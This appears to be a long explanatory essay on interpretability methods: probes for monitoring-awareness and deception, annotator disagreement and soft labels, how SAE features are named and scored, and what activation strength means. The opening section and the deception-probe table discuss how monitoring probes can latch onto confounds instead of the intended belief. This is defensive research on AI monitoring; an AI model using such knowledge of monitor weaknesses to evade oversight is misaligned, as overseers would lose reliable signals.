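In a 2026 forum post, a developer describes a more extreme case than the word "emergency". The developer trained a probe to detect whether a model believed that someone was monitoring it, and the probe had an AUROC of 1.00. Deleting one tag from the prompt, which marked the user as free tier, lowered the AUROC to 0.50. Deleting a random passage of the same length lowered it only to 0.88.

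The developer concluded that the probe had been detecting the tag, not the model's belief that it was being monitored. This is plausible, but the test does not prove it. The tag was the model's only evidence of monitoring, so even if the probe did detect the belief, its AUROC should have fallen to 0.50 without the tag. A better test would give the model the same information in different words. If the AUROC stayed high, the probe could not depend on the tag alone.

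The result also comes from one author's report on a single probe, and the post cites no independent replication. The author invites criticism and offers to retract the finding if the comparison with a random passage is unfair.

### When annotators disagree

Safety labels often depend on which person or model assigns them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Any two models disagreed on 10–20% of the examples. The paper predicts that human annotators would disagree more, as they did in earlier studies, and estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people labelled the dataset again.

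A developer can train on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of the majority label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compares the two approaches on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three people each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. If two choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the majority label is "hate speech", while the soft label is 0.67 for hate speech, 0.33 for offensive and 0 for normal. All three annotators agree that the post is not normal, so the labels would show no disagreement if the only categories were "harmful" and "normal".

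For a detector with two labels, let q be the share of annotators who chose "unsafe" and s the detector's score. Training tries to reduce the loss

−[q × ln(s) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − s)]

which is lowest when s equals q. Three of the five reviewers called the request about cleaning products unsafe, so q is 0.6. A score of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.67 and a score of 0.9 gives 0.98, so training moves the score toward 0.6. With the majority label, q is 1. The losses are then 0.51 and 0.11, and training moves the score toward 1.

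A detector trained on majority labels can still give scores between 0 and 1, because similar requests may get different majorities. But those scores exaggerate how much reviewers agree. If 80% of a large pool of reviewers would call a request unsafe, a random panel of five has a 94% chance of a majority for "unsafe". A calibrated detector trained on the majority labels of many such panels would give the request 0.94, while one trained on the share of reviewers who chose "unsafe" would give it 0.80.

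If a detector is trained on the share of annotators who chose "unsafe" and is calibrated, its score gives the probability that a random annotator from the pool would choose "unsafe". The score can also rank requests by how many annotators would object. As with the cleaning request, it measures degree only if the annotators disagree about where to draw the line. It does not establish definite membership, since a score of 0.80 means that one annotator in five would disagree.

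*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because disagreement often reflects real differences in perception, and cites research showing that annotators' backgrounds affect how they judge politeness. The score therefore depends on who is in the annotator pool. If 70% of one group and 20% of another would call a joke unsafe, then 45% of a pool split equally between the groups would call it unsafe. In a pool where 90% come from the first group, the share would be 65%. Three annotators per example also give only a rough estimate of that share. Even if a pool is evenly split, three randomly chosen members will all agree a quarter of the time.

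### What a category statement should contain

Developers could prevent many misreadings by publishing a short statement of the category each probe has learned. The table gives examples for the high-stakes probes and for a deception probe trained on pairs of instructions.

| | High-stakes probe | Instruction-pair deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | Messages rated 8–10 for stakes, with a confidence of at least 8 | Factual statements after a request for dishonesty |
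| Negative cases | Messages rated 1–3, with the same confidence | The same statements after a request for honesty |
| Who labelled them | GPT-4o, with human checks on some test data | Nobody: the label is the instruction |
| Population | Invented messages in four languages, then six outside collections, half high-stakes | Short statements inserted as the model's reply |
| Known confounds | Words such as "emergency", humour, harmless surroundings | Obedience, the character's role, the wording of the prompt |
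| Controls passed | Works across languages, lengths, tones and styles; beats word statistics | The truth of the statement cannot separate the groups |
| Controls failed | Changing one word can change the label | Same character's prompt; truth against obedience |

A positive label from the first probe would then mean "GPT-4o would probably rate this as clearly high-stakes", and a positive label from the second would mean "this resembles a reply to a prompt that asks for dishonesty". Both meanings are narrower than the probes' names, but a reader can check them.

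Writing the statement would also expose gaps. McKenzie and colleagues give the minimum confidence for their test data as 8 in one part of the paper and 6 in another, and the test conversations would be more clear-cut with a minimum of 8. The statement would also have to list the middle of the scale as untested, because those conversations were discarded, although a live monitor would have to score conversations like them.

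The most important controls separate the intended category from the one the probe is most likely to have learned instead. For a deception probe, these are true replies to prompts that ask for lies, and lies that no prompt asked for. If a probe fails such a test, new training examples may help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that adding examples in four writing styles produced probes that also worked on unfamiliar styles. The developer would then need to update the statement, because the new examples change the category. Jayabahu also recommends testing one unchanged probe across different prompts and models, alongside any retrained versions, since a retrained probe may have learned a different category under the same name. Passing all of these tests shows only that the information is present in the activations. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires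 changing the activations.

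## What the name of a learned feature claims

Researchers choose a probe's training labels, so anyone can look up the examples that define its category. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without such labels, so the name someone later gives a feature is a guess.

### How a feature gets its name

In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a typical way of naming features. A program runs a large collection of text through the language model and the SAE, keeps passages that activate the feature and marks the tokens where the activation is strong. A second language model then describes what the passages have in common. In one example the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", so a natural name would be "idioms". People can also write these descriptions, but there are too many features to name them all by hand. EleutherAI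 estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Researchers then score the name. A model given only the name predicts when the feature is active. In simulation scoring, it predicts the activation at every token, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real values. In detection scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the feature from a mixed set. In generation scoring, it writes new passages to fit the name, and researchers count how many activate the feature.

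These scores treat the name as a description of the feature's inputs. One feature that EleutherAI examined was active on various function words and punctuation marks, but it made the model more likely to write "she" or "her" next. A good name would be "promotes female pronouns", but that describes the feature's effect and hardly helps anyone predict where it is active.

### The if-and-only-if claim

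Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, wrote out what an analyst claims by giving a unit a description. A unit can be a neuron, which is a single element of the original network, or an SAE feature. Let a(q) be the unit's activation on input q, and let D be the set of inputs that fit the description. The claim is that, for every input q,

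a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in D

If a unit's description is "years between 2000 and 2003", the unit should be active on "2001" and inactive on "pizza" and "$5.75". Someone who concludes that a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge because the bridge feature is active assumes that the feature is active only when the passage is about the bridge, while someone who uses the feature to find every mention of the bridge assumes that it is active on all of them.

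Many descriptions are too vague to test in this way. Huang and colleagues give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions in the collection they studied contain the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover mozzarella, or all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might describe units better.

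### A test on 300 neurons

The collection came from OpenAI researchers, who used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions by simulation. About 1,700 descriptions, the top 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of these.

To test the "if" half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. To test the "only if" half, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

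On average, 64% of the inputs that fitted a neuron's description activated that neuron, and 50% of the inputs that activated it fitted the description. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues treat the description as a prediction and the neuron's activity as the truth, so they call the 64% figure precision and the 50% figure recall. When someone uses the neuron to detect the concept, its activity becomes the prediction, so the 64% figure is recall and the 50% figure is precision.

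| Share measured | Description predicts activity | Activity detects the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs fitting the description that activate the unit: 64% | Precision | Recall, or true positive rate |
| Inputs activating the unit that fit the description: 50% | Recall | Precision, or positive predictive value |

F1 is the same in both directions, at 0.56. Used as a detector, the average neuron would miss about a third of the cases, and half of its positives would be wrong. Even that 50% precision may be too high an estimate for ordinary text, because the researchers added sentences written to fit each description.

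The descriptions did contain some information, since randomly assigned ones had an average F1 of zero. But GPT-4's scores did not help identify which of the 300 were better. The correlation between GPT-4's scores and F1 was −0.1, though any correlation would be weak in a sample where every GPT-4 score was above 0.8.

### Names that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to show why a name needs both precision and recall. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three, so its correct name is "pet". The table scores four possible names, again treating the name as the prediction. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

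| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Judged by recall alone, the label "animal" does as well as "pet", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Precision alone does not rule out "dog", because every dog activates the unit. Of the three labels, "pet" has the highest IoU and F1.

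The researchers turned this into two tests and applied them to 18 measures that people use, or could use, to score names. In the first test, they took a correct set of labels and removed half of the positive ones at random, which makes the name too narrow, as "dog" is. In the second, they added as many wrong positives as there were right ones, which makes the name too broad, as "animal" is. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both tests. F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve did. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUROC often failed to penalise names that were too broad.

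Balanced accuracy and AUROC fail mainly when the unit is rarely active, which is normal for SAE features. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and its name fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the texts that fit the name don't activate the feature, so precision is 50%. But the name fits all 10 active texts and correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 99.9%) / 2, or 99.95%. A perfect name would score only 0.05 percentage points more.

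### Why top activations favour broad names

A common check is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the name fits them. This measures only recall, and a broader name can never do worse. Adding a few random inputs hardly helps. OpenAI's simulation scores used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues consider a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the mistake only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If 1 passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although its precision on a test with equal numbers of both years would be 50%.

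Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness. When they made the labels too broad, the correlation score fell for 99.9% of units with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the top activations.

Detection scoring has the same problem if the inactive texts are chosen at random. *Xetrieval* (2026) uses learned features to explain why a search system returns a document. It has a language model sort equal numbers of activating and inactive texts by whether they fit a feature's description. For the invented feature that is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, a test with ten random inactive texts has only about a 1% chance of including one that the name wrongly covers.

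A better test deliberately includes near misses. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and a passage about a bus stop would show this because the feature would not activate on it. Generation scoring might produce such a passage, but it can miss names that are too narrow. If the name is "'stop' after 'don't'", every generated passage may activate the feature, and none will show that the name leaves out "won't". When EleutherAI tried generation scoring on 300 names, the passages written for many of them did not activate the feature. Some names were probably too broad, but the model may also have written the passages poorly.

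Using top activations to name a feature has a different effect from using them to score the name. EleutherAI found that names based only on the strongest examples tended to be too narrow because they left out what weaker activations had in common.

### Whether the model uses the concept

To test whether the model uses what a neuron represents, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which copy a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, they would record the neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is", then run the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation substituted in. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs that give the expected answer.

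The researchers tested groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They replaced the activations of the neurons whose descriptions had the highest scores. On most tasks, the effect was about the same as replacing the same number of random neurons. The neurons described as representing numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen by measuring how closely their activity followed the concept. The network contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

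The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way. This is only weak evidence against any one description. Even in the first layer, where a relatively small group of neurons accounted for most of the effect, that group included hundreds, so a neuron could carry part of the concept and still make no visible difference by itself.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, separates three claims about a "sentiment feature". The feature's activity may predict a text's sentiment, changing that activity may make the model write more positively, or the model may rely on the feature when judging sentiment. Each claim needs its own test, and a name that accurately predicts the feature's activity supports only the first.

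### Later results for SAE features

The figures for GPT-2 XL are now mainly of historical interest. They describe individual neurons in a 2019 model, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers turned to SAEs largely to get units with a single meaning, and some later results are better.

Dugan and colleagues, who built the AI-text detectors with named features described earlier, had language models turn the descriptions of some features into regular expressions, exact patterns that a program can search for. About half of the descriptions matched their features almost perfectly, with an F1 above 99.5%. The others were too broad to varying degrees. This check was informal, and it works best for features that respond to particular words or spellings, because a regular expression can't capture a concept like deception.

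Names for more abstract features are harder to verify. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that could be named "reasoning" because its strongest examples include solving an equation and planning an answer. The paper concludes that the feature detects vocabulary. It was just as active on plain descriptions of objects and data layouts that used the same technical words, and it stayed inactive on paraphrases of its strongest examples, such as "The request seeks practical uses for language processing tech." Inactivity on paraphrases would not count against a feature named after a word, since the survey notes that such a feature need not survive a change of wording.

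### Concept detection and separation

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the weaker and stronger versions of the claim separate names. They treat a concept as a set of inputs, C, and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, N. The feature detects the concept if C lies inside N, apart from cases with zero probability. It separates the concept from everything else in the data if C and N are the same set.

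A unit detects a concept if it is active on every example of that concept, which means a true positive rate of 100% with no limit on false positives. It separates the concept if it is active on those examples and no others, which is Huang and colleagues' if-and-only-if claim. The unit that is active on pets detects dogs, cats and pets, but it separates only pets. It does not detect animals, because it misses the bear. Detection is a weak requirement, since a feature that was active on every input would detect every concept.

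Sometimes it takes more than one feature to identify a concept. In the simplest SAEs, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model has a single activation, inputs in a category have values between 2 and 3, and other inputs have values of 1 or 4. A feature that is active above 1.5 wrongly includes 4, and one that is active below 3.5 wrongly includes 1, but the inputs that activate both are exactly those in the category. In the researchers' tests on photographs, requiring five features to be active instead of one raised the F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.45 to 0.77. It would be wrong to name each of the five features "tench", even though together they identify tench fairly well.

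Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, using a category with exact labels, the first letter of a word or token. For each letter and SAE, they took the features active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of these features roughly matched the letter, and most were broader. The feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and features often responded to tokens with the letter in second place. The researchers suggest the SAEs had learned something like "the letter near the start".

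An ordinary test could easily miss this. A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The 5% figure applies to one kind of spelling category. Requiring each feature to cover 70% of a letter's tokens also rules out narrower features that might match part of the category better.

### SAE features and human annotations

Researchers can start with categories that people have already labelled and look for matching features, rather than naming features and then testing the names. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs with labels for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 features, on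 the models' activations.

For each label, they found the single feature with the highest F1, counting any activation above zero as "on". They also built small groups of features. At each step, they added the feature that best matched the labelled images not yet covered, and they counted a group as active if any of its members was. Groups of up to three generally matched the labels better than single features. When the researchers allowed up to 20 features per group in one SAE, about half of the bird attributes had groups of five or fewer and the rest had larger ones, so a label often had no single feature of its own.

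Subtracting the F1 of an SAE with random weights measured what training had added. For one type of SAE on the everyday scenes, groups of up to ten features scored 0.34 with a small SAE and 0.40 with a larger one. Combining the ten features with the best individual scores gave 0.08 and 0.16, because many of them added false positives. All the SAEs trained on CLIP did much worse than linear probes trained on the labels, so the activations contained information about the categories that the features did not isolate.

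A feature might match a label only because two things often appear together. In one SAE, the top four images for the feature that best matched "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. After checking the pairs, they kept 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes from which the generator had removed an object.

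The score is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. If the "spotted" features turn on in 50 of 100 pairs and the "plain" features turn off in 30, with no changes in the wrong direction, the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. SAEs with random weights scored close to zero. Trained SAEs scored higher, but a good match with the labels did not guarantee a good score on the edited pictures. For one type of SAE on the bird photographs, the match kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score peaked early and then fell sharply.

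Features matched to attributes that should have stayed the same also changed in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it means that a feature that turns on after an edit is not always responding to the intended change. Faulty edits may explain some of these cases, since a blind check rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had passed. The human labels also contain mistakes. One bird with a clearly striped breast was not labeled as having one, so a feature that correctly detected the stripes would have lost points.

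### False discoveries among many features

The SAEs with random weights matched the labels better as the number of features grew, simply because there were more candidates. Anyone who searches a large SAE for a "deception feature" has the same problem. If none of 32,768 features was related to deception, a test with a 5% false positive rate would still pick out about 1,600 of them.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature an artificial copy. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the originals and the copies together. For each feature, W is the size of the original's weight minus the size of its copy's weight. If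 a feature has nothing to add about the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10%, the method selects features with W of at least t, where t is the lowest value for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

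Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 of the 512 most active features, with t at 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11) / 129 is about 0.09.

The 10% limit is an average over repeated uses of the method, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false discoveries. The limit is also guaranteed only if the copies imitate the originals accurately. Enkhbayar generated the copies as if the activations followed a normal distribution, but SAE features are often exactly zero. One of the highest-ranked features was active on only 5% of the sentences, so the limit may not hold exactly.

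Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the features carry no information about sentiment, but the method does not establish this. It limits false discoveries but not misses, so a feature weakly connected to sentiment could easily fall below the threshold. The method also does not test whether a feature's name is correct. A selected feature might respond to praise, to the word "brilliant" or to a genre the reviewers happened to like, and each would need a different name.

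## How activation strength bears on membership

Most of the earlier tests of feature names counted a feature as active whenever its value was above zero. But the values vary widely, and a name that fits a feature's highest values may not fit its lowest.

### Three rules for "on"

An SAE calculates a feature much as a linear probe calculates a score. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, give the formula

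f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the list of activations at one token, w_i is the feature's list of weights and b_i is a learned constant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature is on whenever the sum inside the brackets is positive. The researchers multiply the result by the length of the feature's output direction to get the feature's activation strength, which has no fixed upper limit.

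Training reduces the sum of the SAE's reconstruction error and a penalty on the total activation strength of all features. The penalty keeps most features at zero. In the largest SAE, which has about 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A weak activation remains if, over the training data, it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty.

TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, keep the k largest sums at each token and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs use the learned cut-offs described earlier. The table applies the three rules to five invented features on a passage about San Francisco, with JumpReLU cut-offs in brackets.

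| Feature | Sum | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 (1.0) |
| Tourism | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 (3.0) |
| Bridge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 (0.5) |
| Ferries | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |
| Cooking | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 (0.5) |

"The feature is on" means something slightly different under ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. The bridge feature is on under ReLU and JumpReLU but off under TopK, while the tourism feature is off only under JumpReLU. Under TopK, the bridge feature would turn on without any change in its own sum if the fog feature's sum fell below 0.8.

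### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues examined one feature whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations included references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tests how reliably a concept is present when its feature is active. The paper calls this specificity, but it is positive predictive value, not the true negative rate that statisticians call specificity. The researchers took roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training data and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each one fitted the feature's description. A rating of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the whole context, 1 meant it was only vaguely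 related or related to a distant part, 2 meant it was loosely related to the marked text or related to something nearby, and 3 meant it fitted the marked text cleanly.

Strong activations all received high ratings, but the ratings fell as activations weakened. The researchers ran the same test on features they named "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "monuments and popular tourist attractions". They had chosen all four features because the meanings seemed straightforward, so the results do not show how specific a typical feature is.

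### The objection from the median case

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature fits only its very strong activations. It cites Anthropic's own ratings, by which the bridge is irrelevant to the median text on which the feature is active. The post's author estimates by eye from Anthropic's chart that very strong activations make up less than 10% of the total.

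The invented figures below show how such a feature could still look convincing. They cover 1,000 tokens on which the feature is active and give its activation strength as a share of its maximum.

| Strength | Active tokens | About the bridge | Share about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 700 | 35 | 5% |
| 0.2 to below 0.5 | 220 | 110 | 50% |
| 0.5 or more | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |

Someone who looks only at the strongest examples will think the feature is almost perfect. In a sample with the same number of examples from each row, about half concern the bridge, but among all active tokens the share is only 22%. The post makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's feature browser, which groups examples into evenly spaced intervals of strength without showing how many activations each interval contains.

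The problem matters most if someone uses a feature as an alarm. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system when a "code error" feature is active too often. The feature is also active on many things that are not code errors, so the alarm would go off falsely too often, and raising the threshold would make it miss some errors. In the invented table, a threshold of 0.5 gives a precision of 97.5% but catches only 78 of the 223 active tokens about the bridge. Lowering it to 0.2 catches 188 but reduces precision to 63%. Neither threshold catches mentions of the bridge on which the feature is zero. To find those, the post proposes searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's strength on it.

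One reply to the post suggests weighting activations by strength instead of counting them equally, because removing weak ones affects the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. If the average strengths in the three rows are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, tokens about the bridge make up 22% of the count but about 47% of the total strength.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a study of models trained to have unusual behaviours, reports both the share of active features that are relevant to a behaviour and the share of total activation that those relevant features account for. If four features have strengths of 9, 1, 1 and 1 and only the first is relevant, the two figures are 25% and 75%. Weighting by strength gives a better idea of where most of the activation is, but it does not help a reader interpret a single weak activation.

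Another option is to hide weak activations. The post's author suggests treating a feature as off below about half its maximum. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) found that a higher activation threshold improved the scores of feature descriptions but left fewer features that could be interpreted at all. According to the reply, the filter could also hide several weakly active features that together represent a code error or deception.

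### Why weak activations might be less specific

Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations of what activation strength represents. It may be the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how close the input is to a central example of the concept. In the second case, a Golden Gate Bridge feature would activate strongly for the bridge itself and more weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. The first explanation corresponds to reading a score as a probability, and the second to reading it as a degree of membership.

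Weak activations may also be errors caused by the SAE not separating concepts cleanly. A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Suppose a fog feature adds a tenth of its strength to the bridge feature's sum, and the bridge feature has a bias of −2. A foggy passage with no bridge and a fog strength of 30 adds 3 to the sum, which gives the bridge feature a value of 1. The researchers note that this interference could make it harder for Claude itself, not just the SAE, to activate a feature on exactly the right examples.

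Finally, a feature's name may be slightly wrong. A feature for "famous sights around San Francisco Bay" could activate most strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge, and anyone who checked only the top activations might mistake it for a feature for the bridge alone.

The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict that weak activations will fit the name less well. The table lists some experiments that could.

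| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Add clues before an ambiguous mention of "the bridge" | Strength rises as the meaning becomes clear, and an unmistakable mention of Alcatraz gives almost zero |
| Closeness | Describe Alcatraz in more and more detail | Strength stays moderate, although there is no doubt about the subject |
| SAE errors | Train new SAEs with other starting values, sizes or designs | Strong activations stay on the same text, while weak ones move or disappear |
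| Interference in the model | Remove the other concept's direction from the model's activations | The weak bridge activation disappears |
| Wrong name | Test a broader name on new, weakly activating text | The broader name predicts these activations better |

The clues in the first experiment have to come before the mention because a language model cannot use later words when it processes the mention. The results could also be mixed. A feature might respond moderately to Alcatraz because Alcatraz is a related landmark, and weakly to a recipe because of interference.

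The weak activations on other landmarks suggest that confidence is not the whole explanation, because a passage can name Alcatraz and be perfectly clear about what it means. Closeness does not explain activations on unrelated text very well either. If the median activation really is on text irrelevant to the bridge, many of the weak activations must be due to interference, SAE errors or a mistaken name for the feature.

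### Removing the gradation

One way to avoid interpreting strength is to build features that can only be on or off. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tried this in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* by adding a step after TopK that replaces every positive value with 1. They worried that the exact strength of a feature in an ordinary SAE carries information that people miss when they check only strong activations.

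One example is a continuous feature in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. When its activations were divided into ten equal groups by strength, the top seven groups came from documentation inside Python code. The lower three came from a wider range of text, much of it unrelated to code.

Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input. A language model described each tested feature from 40 examples drawn from across the range of activation strengths, and the researchers used detection scoring on 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones. On SmolLM2-135M, average F1 was at least as high for the binary features. But the binary transcoders reconstructed the layer's output less accurately, and substituting them into the model harmed its predictions more.

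The improvement in F1 also disappeared when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active. Some binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no continuous feature in the layer they compared was active on more than 10%. For example, if 99 features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and have an F1 of 0.9, and one is active on 50% and has an F1 of 0.5, the ordinary average is about 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.57.

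Quirke and colleagues suspect that information from the weak activations moved into these very frequent features. They do not recommend binary features for most purposes, and suggest that mixing binary and continuous features might work better because some concepts are continuous and others are not.

The results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, were more favourable to binary features. When a model had to judge whether a highlighted token activated the feature, the weighted F1 was 0.80 for binary features and 0.66 for continuous ones. When it had to judge whole passages, the scores were 0.70 and 0.67. These results come from a single training run, so they are weaker evidence than the three runs on the smaller model, but binary features may not always lose their advantage.

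Binary features can still match a category imperfectly. One feature had a perfect score for a description based on the verb "search", yet it was inactive on several uses of the word. The random inactive passages used for scoring had not revealed these misses. Binary outputs also hide differences in the strength of the evidence. A feature that barely gets into the top k receives a 1, just like the strongest feature at that token, so marginal and clear cases look the same, as they do when a detector outputs only a label.

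### Whether strength matters to the model

In an appendix to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers argue that a full explanation of a feature must show when it is active and either account for how strongly it is active or show that the strength makes no difference.

The researchers tested this on small language models trained on Python code, with most of the connections between units removed. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they isolated the few units the model needed. These units belong to the model, not to an SAE, so the results apply only indirectly to SAE features.

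The researchers then restricted each unit to two values, ℓ and r. Any value below the midpoint, (ℓ + r) / 2, became ℓ, and any other value became r. With ℓ = 0 and r = 4, for example, 1.9 becomes 0 and 2.1 becomes 4. They introduced the restriction gradually, adjusted the two values during training and measured how much worse the model did on its task. If it did no worse, the exact strengths had not mattered for that task.

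Performance on many tasks held up after the change. The results were noisy, but models with more total parameters generally held up better when the number of non-zero parameters stayed the same. More non-zero parameters also helped, but made the circuits larger and harder to follow. Smaller circuits that are easier to follow may therefore depend more on exact activation strengths.

Some units' activations could not be reduced to two values but were still understandable. One unit had three meaningful activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The activations of others grew steadily through the text, which helped the model pay more attention to recent tokens.

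The activation strength of the unit that tracks nesting depth can also mislead. It depends on the average number of opening brackets per token in the text so far. In a simplified version, one opening bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and so do two in 20. The same strength can therefore mean a single list in a short text or a nested list in a longer one. The researchers used this to make the full model close very long nested lists incorrectly. The same method also worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

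Gao and colleagues describe a related test. If two strengths mean the same thing, replacing one with the other should not change the model's performance. Their models passed on some tasks but not others. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a researcher could replace a strength of 0.6 with 0.9 on clear mentions of the bridge and see whether the model's answers change. If they didn't, the two strengths would be equivalent in practice for the model.

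*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum to change Claude's behaviour. This shows what an extreme value can cause, but not how the weak values that occur naturally affect the model.

### Signals in the extreme tail

The best evidence for relying on strong activations comes from work on concept vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent concepts. Each vector scores tokens as a linear probe does. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that most of these scores are unreliable. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, "person" scores were fairly high around the dog, although no person was there.

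Many tokens that do belong to a concept also have ordinary scores. In one set of photographs, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens labelled with a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from photographs without it. The researchers call the few tokens with extreme scores SuperActivators. Their rule is that a concept is present if

max_i s_c(z_i) ≥ τ_c

where s_c(z_i) is the score of token i for concept c and τ_c is that concept's threshold. They chose each threshold to give the highest F1 on validation data. This is the maximum rule that some probes use, but the threshold is high enough that most tokens belonging to the concept fall below it.

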